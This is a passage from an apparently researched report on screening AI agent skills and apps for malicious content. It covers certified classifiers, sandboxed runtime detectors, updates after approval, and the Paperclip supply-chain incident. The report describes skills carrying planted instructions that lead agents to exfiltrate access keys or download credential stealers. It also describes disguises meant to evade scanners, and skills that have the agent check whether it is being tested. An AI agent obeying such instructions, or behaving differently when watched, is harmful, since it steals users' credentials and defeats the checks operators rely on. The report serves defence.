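The median radius of 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of the file size, but even 128 bytes is large compared with what pattern rules look for. When the researchers ran a commercial rule set on a sample of VTFeed files, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. A publisher could therefore escape most of those rules with changes that a 128-byte certificate would cover.

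A store cares more about malicious apps that pass as benign than about the reverse, and it can shift the protection accordingly. If the detector flags an app whenever at least a share *t* of the copies look malicious, the condition for keeping a malicious verdict becomes

*p*ʳ ≥ 1 + *t* − *m*.

Lowering *t* from 50% to 5% raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes and cut it for benign files from 137 to 10. The detector still missed about 7% of malicious files and flagged 0.5% of benign ones. The researchers kept the false-alarm rate constant by making the underlying network stricter, but they tuned it on the test files, so a new collection would probably produce somewhat more false alarms. A small radius for benign apps does little harm, since few publishers want their harmless app flagged.

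### Estimating the vote

A file of *n* bytes has 2ⁿ possible sets of deletions, too many to compute *m* exactly, so Huang and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 1,000 random copies to choose the verdict and another 4,000 to calculate a lower bound on *m* that holds with 95% confidence. This bound replaces *m* in the formula. If the bound is too low to support the verdict, the detector abstains, which happened for 0.2% of Sleipnir2 files at a deletion probability of 99.5%.

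The number of copies affects the radius. If 3,800 of 4,000 copies look malicious, the lower bound is about 94.4%, and the radius at *p* = 0.99 falls from 59 to 58. If 95 of 100 do, the bound is about 90% and the radius falls to 50.

When all 4,000 copies agree, the bound is 99.93%, which gives a radius of 137 at a deletion probability of 99.5%. The median radius in the table is also 137, so the vote on a typical file must have been unanimous or nearly so.

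At 95% confidence, the number of bytes certified could be too high in up to one certificate in 20. A store that relies on thousands of certificates should require higher confidence, which would reduce the number of certified bytes only slightly. At 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote among 4,000 copies still certifies 137 bytes.

Certifying the 13,904 Sleipnir2 test files with a 95% deletion probability took 65 hours of computing, or about 17 seconds per file, while the unprotected network classified them all in five minutes. Much of that time is avoidable. For a one-megabyte file with a 99% deletion probability, making 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, and classifying them took 0.04 seconds on a graphics card.

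With an LLM judge, by contrast, running the model would take most of the time. At one second per call, judging 5,000 copies of one app would take 83 minutes of model time. The judge would also be reading fragments quite unlike the text it was trained on. Randomised deletion is therefore realistic only with a small classifier that the developer can train.

### Certified classifiers for text

Later methods delete or alter words instead of characters, so the remaining words stay readable. If a 500-character instruction has 80 words and the program deletes 90% of them, eight words remain, and a 95% vote still proves that five edits cannot change the verdict. Each edit can replace an entire word, however the publisher respells it.

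*CERT-ED* (2024) adapts randomised deletion in this way and extends it to more than two classes. On four of five datasets, it was more accurate and covered more altered versions than RanMASK, an earlier method that hides random words. RanMASK's certificates cover only substitutions, so they don't hold if an attacker inserts even one word. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models, but also only against substitutions, and only for a limited number of tokens.

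*Text-CRS* (2023) uses a different kind of random noise for each of four word-level operations, including substitution. It measures some changes by how far they move a word in the model's internal representation. According to *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), such certificates typically fail to cover even one arbitrary edit. They are hard to use for screening because a store can't tell how many letters or words a publisher would have to change to alter the verdict.

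*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates how much one edit can change a classifier's scores, without using random copies. If an edit can reduce the winning label's lead by at most *K* and the lead is *g*, a publisher needs at least *g*/*K* edits to change the verdict. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, explains that the classifier divides each layer's output by the most that the layer can amplify a change, which keeps *K* at or below 1. A single run then gives the radius, about 10,000 times faster than earlier verification methods. The method works only for convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than today's language models.

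In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) try to reduce the number of runs in random-copy methods, which they say often need about 2,000 per input. They run the full certificate on a few hundred sample texts and use the results to set a confidence threshold. For each new text, they then use one run on one random copy to decide whether to certify the verdict. Choosing the verdict still takes 50 runs.

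All three approaches have results on AG-News, a collection of news stories in four topics. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Edits | CERT-ED classifier | Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Zargarbashi and colleagues |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 84.7% | 38.8% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 13.9% | 43.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% | – | 4.5% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the CERT-ED classifier counts edited tokens, which are often whole words, and the low-compute certificate covers only inserted tokens. The low figures in the last row matter more than the ranking. News topics are an easy case, because words about sport or business occur throughout a story, and even there only about one story in seven gets a correct verdict that five edits provably cannot change.

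The certificate that takes less computation also has a weaker guarantee. It limits the average share of inputs on which the method certifies a verdict that an attack has changed, and Zargarbashi and colleagues set this limit at 5%. If one skill in 300 is malicious, the method could certify a wrong verdict on every disguised malicious skill and stay well within that limit. The guarantee also assumes that attackers have no influence over the original texts, but in an open store they write the malicious apps themselves. A store would need a separate guarantee for malicious apps, which requires a sample of them.

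A fixed deletion rate works well when texts are similar in length, but AI apps range from a few words to many pages. AdaptDel therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts. For a text of *n* tokens, the rate is 1 − *k*/*n* or a set minimum, whichever is higher. With *k* = 20 and a minimum of 90%, a text of 200 tokens loses 90% of them and one of 2,000 loses 99%, so both keep about 20. A publisher can change the rate by adding text, and the proof accounts for this.

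On four tasks, including spam detection, this raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most two points compared with the fixed-rate methods. The study also reports that the median number of altered versions covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Only four or five extra edits account for most of such an increase, because a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about ten million different single substitutions.

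### Disguises beyond the radius

Replacing "lottery" with "a draw in which ticket holders win money" takes at least 33 character edits, because the new phrase is 33 characters longer. The same change takes eight word edits, more than the largest radius in the AG-News table. A publisher who rewords a whole paragraph, adds a file or moves the payload to a web page exceeds any of these limits.

Huang and colleagues ran published attacks on their detector to test it outside the certified radius. They used a deletion probability of 97%, which certifies verdicts against edits of at most 22 bytes. One attack added a median of 2.1 megabytes taken from benign programs. On Sleipnir2, it succeeded 99.2% of the time against the unprotected network and 54.1% against the protected one. On VTFeed, its success rate was higher against the protected network, at 100% compared with 76.2%. Random deletion does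 not counter this kind of dilution, because the added material still makes up most of every copy.

The certificate can cover some rewording if edits are counted in larger units. In the malware study, treating each machine instruction as one unit gave a median radius of 137 instructions and an accuracy of 96.8% at a deletion probability of 99.5%. A developer could treat each line of a skill as one unit, and a radius of five would then cover any rewriting of five lines.

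If a skill's payload is on one line, deleting that line makes the skill harmless. A detector that certified its malicious verdict against even one-line edits would have to flag the harmless version too. More generally, the certified radius of a correct malicious verdict must be smaller than the number of edits that would make the app benign, unless the detector misclassifies the benign version. In prose, that number can be as small as a few characters. Deleting four characters from "Do not email the report to strangers" turns it into an order to do so. Huang and colleagues make the same point about sentences that differ by one word and mean the opposite.

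A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict is stable. If the classifier mistakes a malicious app for a harmless one in nearly every copy, that wrong verdict also gets a large radius. Operators should therefore never present a certified benign verdict to users as proof of safety. Developers should report certified accuracy on malicious apps rather than the median radius, which includes wrong verdicts.

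A certificate covers more edits if the detector cleans every app before making the copies. Edits that the cleaner fully reverses, such as replacing a hundred letters with lookalikes, then don't count towards the radius, which leaves all of it for misspellings that the cleaner can't repair. The operator can also send benign verdicts with a radius of zero to a reviewer, since a publisher who stops editing as soon as an app passes will often end up just past the point where the verdict changes.

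## Running the app and checking it again after approval

A publisher can evade any practical certificate by rewording a whole paragraph, but the payload still has to act when the app runs. A skill that steals a password must read it and send it somewhere, however its author worded or encoded the instructions. Dynamic analysis looks for these actions rather than the text that causes them.

By the earlier definition, a disguise keeps the app's behaviour, so *B*(*x*′) = *B*(*x*). A detector that judges only behaviour must give *x*′ the same verdict as *x*, however many edits separate them. But behaviour also depends on circumstances, such as the user's request, the files on the computer and the web pages the app loads. If *e* stands for the circumstances of the test and *u* for those of a user, the detector judges *B*(*x*, *e*) and the user gets *B*(*x*, *u*). An attacker can exploit any difference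 between the two, or replace *x* after the test.

For more than a decade, researchers have evaluated marketplace software by running it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports that a system called Hulk ran 48,332 browser extensions in 2014, and that SkillExplorer ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. Agent skills are harder to evaluate this way because the host agent decides during the run which instructions to follow, and because stolen data can pass through the language model's context (the text it is working with), where ordinary monitoring tools can't track it.

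### Following a secret through a run

Ji and colleagues designed a runtime detector, SkillDetonate, to deal with both difficulties. It starts an ordinary coding agent in an isolated container and has the agent use the skill. In the experiments, the agent was opencode with a DeepSeek model.

A program between the agent and the disk handles every request to open a file. It opens the skill's own files normally. For a sensitive file, such as one that holds access keys, it returns a marker like "#data1", so the agent never receives a real secret. It reports that any other file does not exist.

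SkillDetonate then tracks the marked data. It records which process reads and writes each file, and once a process has read a marked file, it treats everything that process writes afterwards as marked, even if the process has compressed or encrypted the data. Inside a single program, it keeps labels attached to individual values, so it can also track data that the program encodes and sends without saving. It tracks data through the model's context by looking for the marker itself. If the model later writes "#data1" in a command or an email, that text can only have come from the sensitive file.

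Some repackaged skills create their real instructions only while running. SkillDetonate passes any new instruction file a skill writes to the agent in the same session, and the agent treats the file as if it came with the original package.

The verdict depends on two rules. First, marked data may not go to an outside address unless the operator has listed that address as trusted. Second, once the agent has read the skill, it may write only to permitted folders and may not install, download or run a program from an untrusted source.

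Suppose a weekly-report skill contains instructions to copy the user's access keys into a note, compress the note and upload it with the report. The agent receives "#data1" and puts it in the note, which marks the note. The compression program reads the note, so the archive is marked too, and uploading it to an unlisted address breaks the first rule. The detector can flag this without recognising any of the wording in the skill's instructions.

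SkillDetonate's accuracy depends heavily on the operator's lists. A legitimate skill that logs in to a service, such as the phone-call skill that a scanner wrongly blocked, has to send its key to that service. SkillDetonate will flag the skill if the key is in a sensitive file and the service isn't listed. Listing more services avoids such false alarms but gives thieves more places to send stolen data.

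### What SkillDetonate caught

The table shows the share of skills that SkillDetonate flagged. The last column shows results for an evasion method that came from earlier research rather than from Ji and colleagues.

| Skills | Undisguised | Rewritten | Repackaged | Earlier method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SkillJect, malicious | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| SkillJect, benign | 2% | 4% | 0% | – |
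| Real, malicious | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | – |

The study gives two averages for the malicious benchmark skills. The average of the first three columns is 96.7%, which the abstract rounds to 97%, and including the fourth column lowers it to 94.8%. The lower figure is the better guide to performance on an unfamiliar disguise, because it includes a disguise that the detector's designers did not create.

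SkillDetonate detected an average of 87.3% of the real malicious skills. Cisco's rule-based scanner flagged 98.6% of them before they were disguised, but only 10.1% after they were rewritten, while SkillDetonate's rate fell by less than four percentage points. A store has good reason to use both, because SkillDetonate alone would miss some undisguised skills that a lightweight scanner catches.

Ji and colleagues also removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed. Without tracking marked data, the detector flagged any skill that merely touched a sensitive file or the network in a suspicious way, and false alarms rose from 2% to 16% while the detection rate hardly changed. Without the step that carries out newly created instructions, the detection rate for repackaged skills fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

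The figure for real skills covers only the 622 that Ji and colleagues could run in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate missed the other 81 real skills in MalSkillBench, its recall on the undisguised collection would be about 78%. Most of these skills are also so alike that the result is weak evidence of how well SkillDetonate detects rarer attacks.

The false positive rate was measured on only 50 benign skills, each tested in three forms. Even at a rate of 2%, most flags on a large marketplace would be false alarms, but runtime evidence makes these quicker to resolve because a reviewer can see which file the skill read and where the data went.

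### Harm that never happens during the test

In most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so the detector had nothing to observe. Another agent, or the same one in another run, might have followed the instruction. Other skills needed something the sandbox lacked, such as an access key or a server that was still online. A few ran past the 900-second limit.

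A cautious model can make a dangerous skill look safe. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, so that the test covers branches an ordinary agent would decline. Until such an agent exists, a store should at least test skills with the host agents its customers use, including the less cautious ones.

A store also has to avoid counting an incomplete test as a pass. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a validation step that records "inconclusive" if the run never reaches the suspicious part, the agent refuses, or the monitoring is incomplete. The step decides the result by applying fixed rules to the recorded events, regardless of the agent's opinion. *The Devil Wears Markdown* also separates the agent's claims from the monitors' records, and it logs actions that the sandbox blocked. A blocked attempt to send a secret is good evidence even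 though no harm occurred.

Repeating the test helps if the agent obeys a payload only some of the time, but ten clean runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only payloads that work in more than about 26% of runs. If the harm depends on a file that the sandbox doesn't have, repeating the test won't reveal it.

Some malware checks whether it is running in a test environment and, if so, does nothing malicious. Ji and colleagues warn that a skill can instruct the agent to make this check. No runtime detector can completely rule out such evasion, but realistic files and services, varied requests and simulated outside services make it harder.

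### Building a test around each skill

Li and colleagues' SkillSentry addresses the missing circumstances by creating a test environment for each skill. It first works out which files, actions and addresses the advertised task requires, based on the skill's description and the user's inputs. It then searches the package for behaviour that might go beyond these requirements and writes a test plan for each suspicion. A language model discards plans that the package's contents don't support.

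SkillSentry runs the same task four times for each plan, with and without the skill in both an ordinary environment and one containing a decoy, such as a tempting but irrelevant access key. It removes every effect that also occurs without the skill, since the agent or the task must have caused it. A remaining effect counts as a violation only if the action was completed, something in the package explains it, and the advertised task doesn't need it. If the tests can't reach the suspicious behaviour, the verdict is "unresolved".

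One skill was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared when the skill was enabled, but not when the task ran without it. Skill Vetter, the LLM-based scanner, had accepted that description and passed the skill.

An honest but careless programmer could have written the same skill. SkillSentry shows that a skill does more than it advertises, which doesn't prove the publisher intended harm, so a store might reasonably ask for a correction before imposing a ban. SkillSentry can also miss a malicious skill that advertises itself as a backup service, because uploading the user's files is part of the advertised task.

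Li and colleagues tested SkillSentry against four disguises. They used Ji and colleagues' rewriting and repackaging methods, their own version of the earlier evasion method, and POISE, which hides harmful instructions by choosing where in a skill to place them. The last column shows the best F1 score among seven other scanner configurations for each disguise.

| Disguise | SkillSentry recall | SkillSentry false positives | SkillSentry F1 | Best other F1 |
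|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| POISE | 98.4% | 6.7% | 97.6% | 80.9% |
| Rewriting | 100% | 18.0% | 91.7% | 77.3% |
| Repackaging | 100% | 8.0% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Earlier method | 76.0% | 0% | 86.4% | 71.4% |
| Average | 93.6% | 8.2% | 92.95% | 80.07% |

The 80.07% is an average of the best scanner's score on each disguise, with the scanner picked after the results were known. Cisco's scanner with a language model was best on three disguises, and NVIDIA's rule-based SkillSpector was best on the fourth. A store has to choose its scanner in advance, and the best single scanner, Cisco's, averaged 71.2%. SkillSentry's advantage over any single scanner is therefore larger than its advantage over the 80.07% average.

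SkillSentry's false alarms are a problem, though. Its rates in the rewriting test are consistent with nine false alarms among 50 benign skills. If that count is right, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 31%. On the two standard benchmarks that include benign skills, which don't use disguises, SkillSentry flagged 4.2% and 2.3% of the benign skills, compared with 54% and 39% for Cisco's scanner with a language model. Even these lower rates are too high for a marketplace where malicious skills are rare.

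Tests without disguises can be misleading, as they were for Skill Vetter. Running on OpenClaw, it had a slightly higher F1 score than SkillSentry on MalSkillBench (97.4% against 96.4%) and caught 98.7% of the malicious skills. But it caught only 22% of malicious skills that had been rewritten and none that had been repackaged. The LLM judge that Ji and colleagues tested did much better against the same two methods, so Skill Vetter's drop in recall may be due as much to its prompt and the choice of skills as to LLM judges in general.

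SkillSentry relies on reading the package as much as on running the skill. When Li and colleagues had it run skills without first looking for suspicious behaviour, it caught only 8% of malicious skills in SkillTrustBench and 4% in MalSkillBench. SkillDetonate did far better without such guidance, probably because most of its test skills show their malicious behaviour during ordinary use and because its rules require less proof. Leaving out the comparison runs without the skill raised SkillSentry's false positive rate from 3.2% to 10.0%, and accepting attempted actions as evidence raised it to 34.1%.

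The same language model usually has to write the tests and judge the results. Using one model for both tasks averaged 93.6% across the benchmarks, compared with 73.9% when the models differed. An operator who changes the model used for either task should therefore measure the error rates again.

*Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) supports the idea of tailored tests. Its detector identifies the risky parts of a skill, then creates the files and requests needed to test them. The researchers also tested it and static detectors on 20 malicious skills that evolved over several rounds. The static detectors largely failed after one or two rounds, while the runtime detector still caught 19 or 20 in every round. With only 20 skills, its true recall in a round with one miss could be from 76% to 99%.

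### Deciding which apps to run

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. SkillSentry took 119 seconds on a sample from SkillTrustBench but used about 195,000 tokens per skill, nearly 14 times as many as SkillDetonate. Running SkillDetonate on a marketplace of 900,000 skills would take 100 sandboxes 16 days. Running it only on the 20,790 skills that the hypothetical scanner in the first section flagged would take them about nine hours.

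Many studies run only the skills that earlier screening flagged as suspicious. According to *Beyond Maliciousness*, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills and ran the 4,287 (4.4%) that static screening had selected. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) is stricter. It runs a skill in its sandbox only if both its first stage and an independent marketplace scanner flag the skill, and it counts the skill as malicious only if the log then contains a concrete trace of harm.

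This sequence works well for confirming that flagged skills are malicious, because each stage removes false alarms. But as a defence against disguise, it has the same flaw as requiring two flags. If a disguise gets 90% of malicious skills past the scanner, at most 10% of them reach the sandbox.

An operator can reserve some sandbox time for skills that no scanner flagged. Good candidates are skills with files the scanner couldn't read, skills that download something, and skills quickly becoming popular. The operator should add a random sample to estimate how much harm the scanners miss.

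### Apps that change after approval

Even a perfect test applies only to the version tested. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how an attacker exploited this in July 2026. The attacker copied the code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The skills.sh registry first showed installations of the copied skills on 5 July, when the skill files were still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The skills were on the registry's trending list the same day.

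Zenity Labs noticed the malicious skills on 1 August. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the counters showed more than 1.7 million installations, but that total combines several skills and counts some users more than once. Nobody knows how many people lost credentials.

A scanner that approved the skills on 5 July would have been correct. After 11 July, even a runtime test could have missed the payload, because the agent opened the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing. Faster discovery was possible, as researchers showed with two malicious packages that the same attacker published on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. They reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour. However, those packages were malicious from the first upload, so no one could have been misled by an earlier clean version.

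An unchanged package can become dangerous if it relies on a web page. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the security firm AIR changed a page linked from an approved skill. AIR claims to have reached 26,000 agents, but the article says no one else has confirmed this. Such a change may also happen without the publisher's involvement. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, describes skills that cited web addresses meant only as examples, which later redirected some visitors to scams. Manifold Security, which discovered the redirects, observed them on macOS, so a check from a Linux sandbox might have missed them.

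Other apps contain a second function from the start but reveal it only after a trigger. Lin, Hu and colleagues collected 500 such iPhone apps for *CHAMELEOSCAN*, a study presented in February 2026. An app might pass Apple's review as a vaccination calendar and later turn into a service for pirated films. About 70% of the apps required the user to enter a code that the developer shared through private channels. Others changed after a restart, at certain hours or in certain regions.

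These users wanted the hidden function and helped to activate it. Similarly, a custom chatbot could offer forbidden content to people who know a password. A skill that steals from its users can't rely on their help, so its trigger has to be something that happens in normal use, which a tester has a better chance of reproducing.

Lin and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to infer the trigger from an app's reviews, description and identifier. It then operates the app on a real iPhone and compares what appears with the store listing. In a test with 131 working disguised apps and 233 ordinary ones, it detected 71.8% of the disguised apps and raised no false alarms. It detected 95% of the apps that changed on their own or after a restart, but 55% of those that needed a code or similar input.

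Finding the trigger was evidently the main difficulty, since recall was 96.9% on the 97 apps whose trigger professional auditors could work out from user reviews. An app has no reviews when it is submitted, so a store that checks it then should repeat the check once users have written some. The detector also flagged 162 of 1,644 newly released apps, and manual checks confirmed 150 of those 162.

### Keeping an approval valid

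An operator has several ways to reduce the risk of a later change, and none of them covers every case.

| Response | Publisher changes the package | Linked page changes | Hidden function waits for a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Protects until the user updates | No effect | No effect |
| Checking every update | Works if the detector recognises the harm | No effect | Gives another chance to find it |
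| Control of remote content | Blocks downloads from new addresses | Works if the store keeps its own copy | Helps only if the payload is online |
| Narrow permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

With a fixed version, the host agent loads a skill only if its files match the fingerprint that the store recorded at approval. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies this restriction to the agent as well, so nothing may change a skill during a session unless the operator approves it. An approved change creates a new version that must pass verification before the next session. Ji and colleagues point out that checking fingerprints before each run breaks skills that update themselves and doesn't stop a rewritten payload that was there from the start.

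A user who locked the copied Paperclip skills to their current version on 8 July would have kept clean skill files, but one who did so on 12 July would have kept the malicious setup document. A locked copy also never gets security fixes. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 53% of skills that developers had adopted into their own projects received no updates afterwards.

Stores have to keep allowing updates and check each one. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills and found that most revisions changed a rule or procedure, so a store can't assume that an update is cosmetic. Checking only the changed skills takes a manageable amount of computing. If 5% of 900,000 skills change each week, running SkillDetonate on the 45,000 new versions would occupy about 12 sandboxes around the clock. Running it on every skill every day would take nearly 1,600.

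Reviewers would have more trouble keeping up than the sandboxes would. A false positive rate of 2% means 900 wrongly flagged updates a week. The store can reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and showing reviewers only new behavior, such as contacting an address the skill had never contacted before. An attacker might spread a change over several small updates, so the store should also compare the new version with the last one a person reviewed. Users can keep the old version during the review, although this delays urgent fixes.

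Remote content needs separate controls because fingerprints and checks triggered by updates don't cover it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that every package declare its dependencies, permissions and network addresses. The host agent can then block all other addresses. The content at a permitted address can still change later, so the store should keep its own copy of setup guides and record the fingerprint of any program that a skill downloads. Skills that need live data, such as search results, can't work from a stored copy.

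Narrow permissions reduce the harm when other defenses fail. A skill for weekly reports needs access to the calendar and one email recipient, but not to access keys. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from Amazon's cloud division that can check an agent's earlier actions before allowing the next one. For instance, a rule could block network access after the agent reads a password file. The tool is still a preview for some Macs. No permission system prevents misuse of access that the task needs, so a report skill that is allowed to email anyone can still send the calendar to a stranger.

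### Removing an app that people have installed

Removing a malicious skill from the marketplace does not delete installed copies. After the Paperclip case, TechRadar reported that users had to delete the skills themselves. In the later password-stealer campaign, 413 of the 487 repositories were surviving copies of malicious skills, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes another campaign with more than 600 listings in public AI registries, some of which reproduced the original page with its malicious download link.

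A store can block installed copies of withdrawn versions by publishing their fingerprints and having host agents refuse to load any copy that matches. This works only for agents that check the list, and changing one character in a copy gives it a new fingerprint that isn't on the list. The store should therefore also notify everyone who installed the skill.

Deleting the skill doesn't undo a theft. The malware in that GitHub campaign stole active login sessions as well as passwords, so changing passwords alone would have left the thief logged in. The researchers who uncovered the campaign therefore advised victims to isolate the computer and revoke sessions, access tokens and developer credentials.

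To decide who needs to take these steps, an operator has to know which version each computer ran. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) found that the documented event logs of Claude Code and Codex identify a skill but not its revision. In the Paperclip case, an operator couldn't use such a log to tell a user who ran the clean copy on 8 July and never updated it from one who ran the malicious copy on 12 July. Zenity Labs advised users to replace accessible credentials if they could not rule out that the malware had run. Recording the skill's fingerprint each time an agent loads it would let many of them rule that out and avoid replacing their credentials.
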